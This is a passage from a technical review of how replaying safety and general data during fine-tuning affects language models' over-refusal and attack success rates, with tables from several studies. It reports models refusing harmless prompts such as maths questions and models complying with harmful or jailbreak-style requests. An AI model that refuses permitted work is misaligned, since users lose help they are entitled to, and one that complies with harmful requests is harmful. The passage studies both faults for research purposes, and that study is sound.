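| Refusals of school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals of ordinary chat prompts (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench-Hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| ASR on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

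Matched prompts led to far less over-refusal with about one-ninetieth as many examples, but the attack success rate was somewhat higher. Over-refusal still remained above its starting level, although the paper's text says refusals fell below the baseline.

The match had to be close. When GPT-4o rewrote the 248 prompts to drop one detail from each original, refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, and looser rewrites raised them to 60%. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the attack success rates are rough.

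Llama-3 refused nearly all the mathematics questions, unlike the model in the linear example. There, a mathematics question is too different from a harmful prompt for the model to refuse it. Perhaps Llama-3 learned to answer anything that looked like Alpaca and refuse everything else, much as a bias term favors new classes on every image. Matched prompts would prevent this, because they differ from the harmful prompts in little besides the harm. When Xue and colleagues trained the same model by reinforcement learning with Alpaca data, it refused no mathematics questions but 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard, which is closer to the linear example.

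In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the refusals while keeping the replay data fixed. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts. In one version, each response to a harmful prompt opened with a stock refusal and then explained the danger. In another, it gave only the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on the first version and 71% after the second. Its average score on six capability tests was 54.1 after the first and 53.3 after the second. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

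If ordinary replay determined the amount of over-refusal, these two models should have over-refused about equally. Both also started as pretrained models with no chat training, so they had learned little about answering such requests that they could then forget.

Kim and Kim also linked over-refusal to individual words. They added the stock refusal only to responses to the roughly 51 harmful prompts containing one chosen word. With "shoot" as the word, the model answered 72% of harmless prompts about shooting, down from 88% with explanations alone. With "kill", the rate fell only from 82% to 76%, a difference of three prompts out of 50. The model also answered fewer prompts about money whichever word they chose, so the effect was not entirely specific to the chosen word.

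Repeating the same opening phrase causes part of the over-refusal, even when the phrase isn't a refusal. The model answered only 44% of XSTest's safe prompts when every explanation opened with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal. It answered 55% when the refusal was worded in fifteen different ways, and 71% when there was no opening phrase.

### Building a training set of borderline prompts

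XSTest and OR-Bench provide test prompts but no answers to train on. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides both, with about 15,000 training prompts paired with responses and 1,100 test prompts checked by people, across 44 categories.

One language model wrote prompts meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, using people, places and objects from existing harmful prompts. A second model judged whether each prompt was actually unsafe, and the first used its feedback in the next attempt. A prompt was kept only if at least one of a pool of models refused it and a final check found it harmless. The training responses describe the safe and unsafe readings of the request, answer the safe one and warn about the unsafe one.

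Zhang and colleagues trained five pretrained models on 12,000 general instructions, with or without 1,300 FalseReject examples. For the two largest, the share of prompts refused outright was:

| Model | Test | General data only | With FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | FalseReject | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | OR-Bench-Hard | 55.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FalseReject | 34.5% | 0.8% |
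| Qwen2.5-7B | OR-Bench-Hard | 46.7% | 22.5% |

Safety scores held steady or rose slightly for both models, and so did scores on mathematics and general knowledge. The 10% share of borderline data helped much more than the 1% that Lu and colleagues used, but the prompts and responses also differed. The improvement was much smaller on OR-Bench-Hard than on prompts built the same way as the training set, so a borderline dataset needs to be broad as well as large.

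A survey of 29 released models on FalseReject's test prompts offers weaker evidence against the forgetting account. Larger models forgot less in the experiments on ordinary text, but they did not consistently over-refuse less in this survey. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78% of the prompts, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied with 56%. Meta may have trained the two models differently, which could easily hide an effect of size.

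### How gradients from harmful prompts favor refusal

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked why models over-refuse even when every training label is correct. For each borderline prompt, they computed one gradient for training the model to answer helpfully (g_help) and another for training it to refuse (g_refuse). They compared both with the average gradient from harmful prompts (g_harm).

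Let m be the log probability of the refusal minus that of the helpful answer. A step of size η on the harmful prompts changes it by

change in m ≈ η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gradient for refusing harmful prompts was more similar to the gradient for refusing borderline prompts than to the gradient for answering them, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also tended to push the model toward refusing borderline ones.

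The gradients from harmful prompts were also concentrated in a few directions, with ten directions accounting for 78% of their total squared length. That share was 57% when Chen and colleagues paired ordinary prompts with the same refusals, and 29% when they paired them with helpful answers. Repetitive refusal text therefore explains part of the concentration, which fits Kim and Kim's results.

In all three models, the effect within these directions was strong enough for the formula to predict a rise in m for 70% to 84% of held-out borderline prompts. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was only 0.24 to 0.37, so the formula captures a real tendency but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

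Their training method, GOAL, uses "refusal-orthogonal projection" to remove the components of each borderline example's gradient that lie along the ten directions. It leaves gradients from harmful and ordinary examples unchanged. In the linear example, this would replace the borderline vector with the part of it perpendicular to the harmful vector. A replay step would then lower the borderline score without changing the harmful one, but only by 36% as much as it would without the projection.

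Chen and colleagues give another reason for the projection. Along these directions, training on the helpful answer raised the probability of the refusal by more than that of the answer itself for 70% to 76% of held-out borderline prompts.

GOAL's second component pushes apart the final-layer representations of harmful and borderline prompts. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a simple classifier ranked a random harmful prompt above a random borderline one 86% of the time at layer 13, but only 68% of the time at layer 29. The model therefore represents the difference between the two, but less clearly in later layers.

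Chen and colleagues trained three chat models on 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 borderline examples. They compared GOAL with plain fine-tuning on the same data and with ACTOR, a method from *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) that shifts the internal activations for harmless prompts away from a refusal direction and those for harmful prompts toward it. Average over-refusal on five tests was as follows, with five random seeds for each trained model:

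| Model | Before | Plain fine-tuning | ACTOR | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 38.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.0% | 16.5% | 16.2% | 10.4% |

GOAL beat ACTOR by a statistically significant margin in 13 of the 15 pairings of model and test. Between 2.6% and 3.6% of GOAL's responses to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts were unsafe, about the same as with plain fine-tuning. Three human raters who did not know which method produced each response judged 76% of GOAL's responses useful, compared with 66.5% for plain fine-tuning.

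Controls on Llama-2-7B support the choice of directions. Projecting away ten random directions, or ten taken from ordinary examples, led to more over-refusal than plain fine-tuning. Halving the weight on harmful examples reduced over-refusal on most tests but raised unsafe responses on JailbreakBench from 4% to 14%.

For both Llama models, plain fine-tuning achieved most of the reduction in over-refusal, probably because its data included the 100 borderline prompts. Every version included those prompts, so the results don't show how much they contributed compared with the ordinary examples. The main results also come from older models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, tested mostly in English and judged by a language model. The newer Qwen3-8B over-refused less to begin with, averaging 7.3% at the start, 6.2% after plain fine-tuning and 4.7% after GOAL. Chen and colleagues do not claim that gradient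 overlap is the only cause of over-refusal.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

A cleaner replay experiment would train two copies of one model on the same refusals, adding ordinary examples for one copy and an equal number of borderline examples for the other. All the answers would come from a single source. The experimenter would then plot over-refusal against each test prompt's similarity to the harmful training prompts. If over-refusal is a kind of forgetting, ordinary examples should reduce it about equally at every level of similarity. If it is over-generalization, ordinary examples should leave a peak among the most similar prompts, and borderline examples should flatten that peak.

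Another test is to write the first few words of a helpful answer and let the model continue. If the model has forgotten how to answer, its continuation should be worse than the original model's. If the continuation is just as good, the model can still answer, and training changed only whether it refuses.

A separate experiment should test the mathematics refusals by adding a few mathematics questions to the Alpaca data. If the model then answers mathematics questions but still refuses borderline prompts, the replay data must include both varied ordinary examples, to stop refusal from becoming the default, and borderline examples, to limit what the model treats as harmful.

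## Which data should be replayed, and how much?

A developer using replay has to choose where the examples come from, what they contain, which ones to keep and how many to add. Ordinary text for general-data replay is easy to find, but data for safety replay is harder to get because few companies publish the data they used to train their models to refuse.

### Replaying ordinary data

OpenAI was already replaying pretraining text during preference training in 2022. The reinforcement learning that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT maximized

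average of [reward − β log(p_new / p_SFT)] + γ × average of log p_new(pretraining text)

The first average is over the model's responses to customers' prompts. β sets the strength of a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model, and γ sets the weight on predicting pretraining text. With γ at zero, the model got worse at public tests, a decline known as the alignment tax. Replaying pretraining text reduced the decline on every test and lifted the model above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labelers liked the responses about equally with and without replay.

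Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than replaying pretraining text. When Ouyang and colleagues varied γ, the weight on the pretraining text, they found a value that reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP while lowering reward only slightly. Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, lowered reward a lot and never fully restored either score. This is probably because their penalty applied only to responses to customers' prompts, while the pretraining text covered much of what GPT-3 had learned. The KL penalty that Marek and colleagues found so effective applied to the replayed text itself.

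Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, describes a current recipe. The AI company Locai Labs took Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, and taught it Welsh, British customs and the use of a computer terminal. This is task training, not safety training, but the replay set has the same purpose of protecting general capability. NVIDIA publishes its training data, so Drayson could combine original and self-generated examples:

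| Replayed material | Examples | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's original instruction-following data | 15,000 | 52.0 million |
| The model's own answers to public chat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 million |
| The model's own extended reasoning | 2,060 | 3.3 million |

These make up 22% of the examples in the training set but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal examples average about 20,000 tokens each.

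The finished model scored 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 93.6% for the original, and followed instructions as well or better. On AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, its harm score fell from 78.6% to 73.4% without reasoning and from 55.4% to 53.8% with reasoning. Safety does not seem to have declined, even though the replay set did not target refusals, but the original model's harm scores were already so high that it had little safety to lose.

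Drayson reports no 120-billion-parameter run without replay, so the benefit of replay is uncertain. Results were mixed on a 4-billion-parameter model. With reasoning on, the new training cut the IFEval score from 88.7 to 86.1 and GSM8K from 85.8 to 81.7. Adding self-generated chat answers brought IFEval back to 88.2 but left GSM8K at 81.1, as the coverage prediction would suggest. With reasoning off, however, the model with replay kept its mathematics performance and lost 3.7 points on IFEval. Drayson also changed other training settings between runs, so these trials can't establish whether replay helps.

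### Finding a substitute for unpublished refusals

Someone who fine-tunes an open model usually has to replace the original safety data with a public dataset or with examples from the model itself. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, compared these options. Their method, generative replay for safety alignment preservation, has four steps:

1. Tell the model that it refused a request on some subject, such as theft or privacy violation, and ask it to repeat the request. The prompt also supplies the opening words of the reply, so the model continues by inventing a request. Fang and colleagues did this 512 times for each of 38 subjects.
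2. Discard requests that are garbled, trivial, repetitive or off the subject.
3. Have the model answer the remaining requests. WildGuard, a safety classifier, flags unsafe answers, and the model then writes a refusal to replace each one.
4. Mix the results into the task data. Where possible, half of the safety examples are requests that the model first answered unsafely.

The first three steps take about 13 minutes on one H100 processor.

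Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, and safety data made up 10% of the examples. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and medical exam questions. The table shows the average share of harmful responses across the five tasks and four sets of test prompts. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets.

| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails | Aegis | Original safety data | GR-SAP |
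|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 14.01% | 2.53% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 31.60% | 3.62% | – | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 42.21% | 11.78% | – | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 43.42% | 12.81% | – | 13.68% |

Accuracy on the new tasks mostly changed by less than a point. The main exception was Mistral, which lost about 9 points on the pronoun task and 4 on the medical questions, with large differences between runs.

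Self-generated data worked as well as the original for OLMo 2, the only one of the four models whose original data is public. But OLMo 2 produced so few harmful responses without replay that replay had little to prevent. A model that loses more safety during fine-tuning would provide a better test.

Most of the benefit for Llama 3 came from correcting the model's mistakes. Replaying its raw answers left the rate of harmful responses at 5.91%, barely below the 6.28% without safety data. Excluding the unsafe answers brought the rate to 4.99%, and revising them into refusals brought it to 0.58%. The rate before any fine-tuning was 3.73%, so the revised data made Llama 3 safer than it was originally, which means it provided additional safety training as well as preserving old behavior.

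Revision may also have increased over-refusal, which Fang and colleagues did not measure in the main experiments or the appendices. In their example of an unsafe answer, Llama 3 agrees to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider that request harmless, but revision turns such answers into refusals. WildGuard also judged the final results, so a model that learned to refuse whatever WildGuard flags would score well even where WildGuard is wrong.

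Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, tested GR-SAP data under different conditions and got weaker results. They made safety data only 1% of the mixture and trained LoRA adapters at a much higher learning rate, on seven tasks that included coding and translation. Attack success rates for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral were 20%, 19% and 79% without safety data; 12%, 10% and 54% with randomly chosen GR-SAP examples; and about 7%, 14% and 38% with random examples from Aegis. Both datasets lowered the rates for all three models, but the self-generated GR-SAP examples beat the public Aegis ones only for Qwen2.5.

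### How a safety dataset can make a model less safe

Fang and colleagues removed every answer labeled unsafe from BeaverTails, but the remaining data still made three of their four models much more harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adding 1% of randomly chosen BeaverTails data also raised Llama 3's attack success rate from 20% to 59%.

The likely cause is that a safe answer isn't always a refusal. One BeaverTails prompt asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. The answer describes this as a surprise for a friend who enjoys eating bugs and suggests how to do it. Llama 3 had refused the same request before fine-tuning, so training on that pair would weaken the refusal.

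Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, found evidence for this explanation. They had GPT-4o mini replace the unsafe answers to about 3,000 BeaverTails prompts with refusals, for about $0.70. At every dataset size they tried, these pairs led to a lower attack success rate than BeaverTails pairs already labeled safe. The two sets contained different prompts, though, so the refusals may not explain the whole difference.

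Safety datasets can also contain the opposite mistake, refusals of harmless instructions. Pham and colleagues found such refusals when they sorted another safety dataset with WildGuard. In one, a request to research the laws on store robbery in Kentucky gets a lecture on why robbery is wrong. Replaying such an example directly trains the model to over-refuse. Developers therefore have to check each prompt together with its answer, so that the replay set contains helpful answers to truly harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones.

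The form of the prompt matters too. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained models on refusals of either harmful questions or the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions obeyed harmful instructions more often. A replay set should therefore include requests in several forms, even when they concern the same crime.

### Balancing harmful and borderline prompts

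Pham and colleagues tested what a safety set should contain by adding 50 examples of one kind at a time to 20,000 Alpaca instructions. They compared refusals of harmful prompts, harmless answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless prompts, and helpful answers to harmless prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts reduced harm the most, and general helpfulness hardly changed. But scores for harm and ordinary helpfulness don't reward answering borderline prompts, so they favor refusals.

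*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the other side of the balance. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* compares training on harmful prompts alone with training on the same prompts plus an equal number of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. The experiment used either the hardest harmful prompts or a random selection. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

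| Measure | Harmful prompts only | With borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on WildJailbreak, hardest prompts | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| ASR on WildJailbreak, random prompts | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts in jailbreak style | 74–84% | 30–51% |
| Refusals of plain harmless prompts | 32–36% | 14–17% |

Adding borderline prompts raised attack success by a few points but reduced over-refusal by much more. The model still refused between a third and a half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. Training on the hardest harmful prompts protected the model better than training on random ones, but adding borderline prompts then reduced over-refusal by less. The harmful examples were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the borderline examples and the extra training they required.

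*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also found the best balance with equal numbers of safety examples and examples meant to reduce over-refusal. It combined 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 of the former with between 600 and 1,400 of the latter, and 1,200 of each worked best. Equal numbers are a reasonable starting point for safety fine-tuning, but the search was narrow, and the result may not carry over to safety replay during task training, where the model already refuses.

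More data does not make up for badly written refusals. Kim and Kim repeated their comparison of explanations and stock refusals using 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples, and explanations alone led to less over-refusal at every size.

### Selecting the most useful refusals

If safety examples are scarce, the developer can choose them more carefully. Pham and colleagues drew from a pool of 2,483 examples. Their most reliable method kept only refusals of harmful prompts and took equal numbers from each category of harm. They compared it with random selection from the whole pool, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the same 20,000 Alpaca instructions each time. The attack success rate on SALAD-Bench, a set of harmful prompts strengthened with jailbreak techniques, was about 58% without safety data. With it, the rates were:

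| Safety examples added | Random selection | Balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Selection mattered most at 100 to 150 examples and made little difference by 500, when a random sample probably covers most kinds of harm. Another selection method cut the average harm score by 41% with 100 examples. The paper's abstract describes this as 0.05% additional data, but 100 examples added to 20,000 is 0.5%.

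The Llama 2 model's name suggests it was the plain pretrained version. If so, the refusals were mostly new to it, and training on them was not really replay. But the balanced selection also gave lower harm scores than random selection in the chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which had already learned to refuse.

Zhang and colleagues selected examples based on what a particular model gets wrong. In a preliminary test, they sorted harmful prompts by whether the model already refused them, then paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on prompts the model had answered unsafely led to fewer harmful responses than training on prompts it already refused. Because the refusals were identical, the result supports Fang and colleagues' finding that a model's failures make the best safety examples.

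DataRx turns this into a score. It compares the model's internal representation of an answer with the average representations of 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers. The refusal score is the answer's cosine similarity to the refusals minus its similarity to the harmful answers, averaged over all layers. Each candidate example then gets

value of example = refusal score of the dataset's answer − refusal score of the model's own answer

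For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.140 and Llama 3's own answer scored −0.100, so the example's score was the difference, 0.240. The insect example scored −0.271 because the model's refusal scored higher than the dataset's answer.

Selection helped most when the dataset was poor. With 1% BeaverTails data, Llama 3's average attack success rate was 59% for randomly chosen examples, 28% for Pham and colleagues' balanced refusals and 14% for DataRx. With Aegis, the rates were 7.5%, 6.0% and 4.3%. But good selection can't fully make up for a weak model. Mistral's rate was still 62% when DataRx chose the BeaverTails examples.

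### How much to add

Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that too much safety data causes over-refusal. They fine-tuned pretrained LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples substantially reduced harm. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

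Capability tests did not reveal the over-refusal. LLaMA's scores on three question-answering tests changed by at most 0.3 points as the number of safety examples rose from zero to 2,000. Ordinary instructions made up 91% of even the largest mixture, so a large share of general data did not prevent over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set contained too few prompts like those in XSTest, which fits the over-generalization account.

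Pham and colleagues found that as they added safety data, over-refusal on XSTest rose and each addition reduced harm by less. The first 250 randomly chosen examples cut the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench by about 44 percentage points, and the next 750 cut it by only 7 more. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of safety data during mathematics training and found that lower attack success generally came with more over-refusal.

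Adding more safety data can make a model less safe. Fang and colleagues varied the share of GR-SAP data from zero to 30%. When they trained Llama 3 on GSM8K, 0.86% of its responses on WildJailbreak were harmful with 10% safety data, compared with 8.07% as the share approached 30%. They suggest that too much synthetic data adds noise that blurs the boundary between safe and unsafe requests.

Another possible cause is a shortage of revised refusals. A 30% share of the GSM8K mixture would need about 1,075 of them to keep the intended half-and-half balance, but fewer than 10% of the model's original answers were unsafe. If the revised refusals ran out, the additional examples would all be ones the model already handled, and such examples gave Llama 3 little protection in the exclusion test. Zhang and colleagues also found that more Aegis data sometimes raised the attack success rate, and they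 suspect overfitting to a narrow range of harms.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, recommends that general data make up 40% of the safety fine-tuning mixture. The developers had first added refusal data while keeping the number of general examples fixed. General data fell from 49% to 10.6% of the mixture, and over-refusal nearly doubled. They then varied the general share from 10% to 60% and found the best balance between 30% and 50%. At 40%, the model handled 15 of 16 harmful prompts safely (93.8%) and refused 3 of 34 harmless ones (8.8%). With so few prompts, one or two different answers could have changed the recommendation.

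The amounts that these studies recommend or use look inconsistent:

| Study | Main training data | Added data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethune and colleagues | Text from a new domain | Pretraining text | 1% |
| Drayson | Welsh, British customs, terminal use | General data | 22% of examples, 10% of tokens |
| *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* | Refusals and helpful answers | General data | 40% |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 20,000 instructions | Safety data | 500–1,000 examples (2–5%) |
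| Pham and colleagues | 20,000 instructions | Selected refusals | A few hundred examples (1–2%) |
| Fang and colleagues | Five tasks | Self-generated refusals | 717–1,024 examples (10%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven tasks | Selected refusals | About 70–100 examples (1%) |

The percentages differ partly because 40% is the share of general data in a refusal dataset, while 10% is the share of refusals in a task dataset. The goals also differed, since Bethune and colleagues were trying to prevent a rise in pretraining loss and the Manacá developers were trying to limit over-refusal. The 40% result therefore doesn't contradict the prediction that a few percent of general data recovers most lost capability.

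The amounts of safety data used in different studies are closer in number of examples than in percentage. Bianchi and colleagues' 2–5% and Fang and colleagues' 10% both come to 500 to about 1,000 examples. Perhaps a model needs a certain number of varied refusals, however large the task dataset is. But a longer run on more task data may erode more safety. Pham and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for much smaller or larger task datasets, since they used about 20,000 examples throughout.

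The amount of safety data needed also depends on the starting model and the learning rate. A pretrained model has to learn refusal from the added examples, while a chat model only has to keep it. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 greatly increased the loss of safety on most tasks, although it usually improved task accuracy. A share of safety data that is enough at a low learning rate may therefore be too small at a high one.

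Counting examples can also be misleading when answers differ in length. In Fang and colleagues' medical task, the correct answer is a single letter. A 10% share means 922 safety examples and 8,294 medical ones. If the refusals average 40 tokens and the loss counts every answer token equally, the refusals supply about 82% of the training signal. If the medical answers were 200 tokens long, the refusals would supply about 2%.

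This may help explain why safety replay protected some of Zhang and colleagues' models much better on some training tasks than on others. Adding 1% random Aegis data cut Mistral's attack success rate from 77% to 16% when the model was trained on the pronoun task, but only from 82% to 81% when it was trained on code. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also fell from 90% to 28% with GSM8K, whose answers include several steps of working. A developer should therefore report the replay data's share of answer tokens as well as its share of examples, and choose the amount by measuring attack success, over-refusal and task performance at several settings.

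## Should replay teach chosen answers or preserve the old model's outputs?

Developers can replay a harmful request in two ways. Supervised replay trains the model to produce a chosen refusal, while output distillation trains it to keep the output probabilities, or the scores behind them, that it had before the new training. Both methods would lead to much the same behavior if the old model handled every request well, but they differ when it sometimes answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

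Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the two methods on the same replay examples. Supervised replay made their models safer than they were originally, but also made them refuse many more harmless prompts. Output distillation kept the models close to their original behavior, including its faults.

### One loss with two switches

The comparison builds on dark experience replay, a method for image classifiers. In *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) stored old images along with the network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Later training penalized any change in those logits. For an image labeled as the digit 2, the logits also record how much it resembles a 3. They also tested DER++, a version that replays the correct labels as well, because stored logits can be badly biased when the data changes abruptly.

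Ruellan and Benavides-Prado adapted this to language models with the following loss:

loss = task loss + β × (next-token loss on the replayed answers) + α × (mean squared difference between new and old logits on those answers)

The old logits come from a frozen copy of the model made before task training. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions: task training alone, supervised replay (β = 1), output distillation (α = 1), and both together. Weighting both terms at 1 doesn't make them equally strong, because they measure different things on different scales.

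Suppose the old model starts its response to a harmful request with a refusal 70% of the time and with a helpful answer otherwise. Supervised replay of a refusal pushes the refusal probability toward 100%. Distillation has no effect at first, because the new model's logits still equal the old model's. If task training then lowers the refusal probability to 40%, distillation pulls it back toward 70%, while supervised replay still pushes it toward 100%.

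### The experiment

The replay buffer, a fixed set of examples for reuse, came from the public safety dataset WildJailbreak. It held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks, with helpful answers. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept only prompts that the starting model already handled correctly, but took the answers from the dataset.

For each of the three tasks (code completion, German summarization and science questions), they mixed the whole buffer with 5,000 task examples, so replay made up 9% of the data. They trained a LoRA adapter on the mixture and merged it into the model before starting the next task. The main models were the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

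The table averages results over three of the six possible task orders, the only ones for which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran all four versions. ASR is for 240 plain HarmBench requests, and the over-refusal rates are for XSTest's 250 safe prompts and 500 OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

| Model | Training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None (starting model) | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
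| Mistral | Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral | Supervised replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral | Output distillation | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama | None (starting model) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama | Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama | Supervised replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama | Output distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
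| Llama | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

With supervised replay, Mistral answered only two or three of the 240 harmful requests, but it refused about two thirds of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. With distillation, it avoided the damage from task training but still answered nearly half the harmful requests.

Task training alone made both models refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 61 points, but its attack success rate rose by more than 32 points.

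The differences are too large to be due to chance or the training procedure. The replay versions made 1,032 weight updates per task, compared with 936 for task training alone. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated task training with 1,032 updates and no replay loss, average attack success rose by at most 3.3 points. Repeating one task order with three random seeds gave the same pattern.

All these rates come from automated judges, the HarmBench classifier for harmful answers and WildGuard for refusals, and no one checked a sample by hand. The tests also used fixed harmful prompts, not attacks that adapt to the model. On three other sets of fixed harmful prompts, Mistral's average ASR was between 0% and 2% with supervised replay and between 30% and 39% with distillation.

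### Why one over-refusal benchmark is not enough

The two starting models each refuse 12 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, but Llama refuses more than five times as many OR-Bench-Hard prompts as Mistral.

OR-Bench-Hard is harder by design, because it contains only prompts that several models refused. WildGuard is unlikely to be the cause of Llama's high rate, because Cui and colleagues measured 69.3% for Llama-3-8B on the full set with GPT-4 as the judge. They also found that the rate varied by subject, from 33% for sexual content to 90% for self-harm, so a different mix of subjects would change the overall rate for the same model.

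Supervised replay raises Llama's over-refusal by 20 points on XSTest but by only 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, partly because Llama already refuses most of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Either benchmark alone would therefore be misleading about the effect on Llama. Mistral's over-refusal rises by 23 points on XSTest and 53 on OR-Bench-Hard.

Which model refuses more harmless prompts can depend on the benchmark. In *FalseReject*, Zhang and colleagues tested eight chat models on five sets of harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer XSTest prompts than the larger Llama-3.3-70B (8.8% versus 15.6%) but more of FalseReject's own test prompts (48.1% versus 31.5%). A developer should therefore use at least two over-refusal tests and report the starting model's refusal rate on each.

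### Why distillation keeps the old model's faults

The replay buffer contained no prompts that the starting model had answered harmfully, so distillation did not directly train the model to give harmful answers. But a model that refuses a request can still assign a fairly high probability to complying, and distillation preserves that probability. Distillation also does not train the model to refuse other requests that it used to answer. Mistral therefore kept most of its tendency to answer HarmBench requests, and Llama kept its tendency to refuse OR-Bench-Hard prompts.

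Supervised replay trains a model to give the supplied answers, even where the old model would have answered differently. Because 70% of those answers were refusals, it made both models refuse more, including on prompts outside the buffer. This fits the over-generalization account of over-refusal. The 150 helpful answers evidently did not prevent the extra refusals outside the buffer, even though they answered harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

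Developers who want to preserve capability usually want to keep the old model's behavior, and a KL penalty on replayed text worked very well for Marek and colleagues. For safety, the result depends on the quality of the teacher, the model whose outputs the new model is trained to match. Alssum and colleagues distilled from a teacher they had already trained for safety, and got a low attack success rate but more over-refusal than with plain fine-tuning. A developer with a flawed chat model could likewise correct its refusals first, then use the corrected model as the teacher for later task training.

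Supervised replay can also preserve old behavior if the old model writes the answers. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the source of the answers mattered more than the form of the loss. Forgetting was 3.1 points with next-token loss on the old model's sampled answers to ordinary instructions, 2.4 points with a loss that matched the old model's full probabilities, and 7.5 points with a dataset's answers. The dataset's answers also lowered MMLU scores in one of the three models, by 18 points in one domain and 12 in the other.

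Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test supervised replay with the starting model's own answers. The result would probably depend on whether the developer filtered those answers. If the old model refuses a request 70% of the time, training on all its sampled responses should preserve that rate. If the developer discards the harmful responses and trains only on the refusals, the target refusal rate rises to 100%. The same shift would explain why Fang and colleagues' corrected answers made Llama 3 safer than it had been before fine-tuning.

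### Combining the two signals

If supervised replay and distillation acted independently, adding supervised replay would lower attack success by the same amount with or without distillation. The interaction term measures the departure from this. For Mistral's ASR it is:

(both − distillation) − (supervised replay − tasks only)
= (7.1 − 46.7) − (1.0 − 69.6)
= −39.6 + 68.6
= 29.0 percentage points

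Supervised replay lowered ASR by 68.6 points on its own but by only 39.6 when added to distillation. Most of this 29.0-point difference was unavoidable because ASR can't fall below zero. If the two effects had simply added up, the combined ASR would have been 1.0 + 46.7 − 69.6 = −21.9%, so at least 21.9 points of the difference come from this limit. For Llama, the difference is 33.6 points, and at least 32.2 of them come from the limit.

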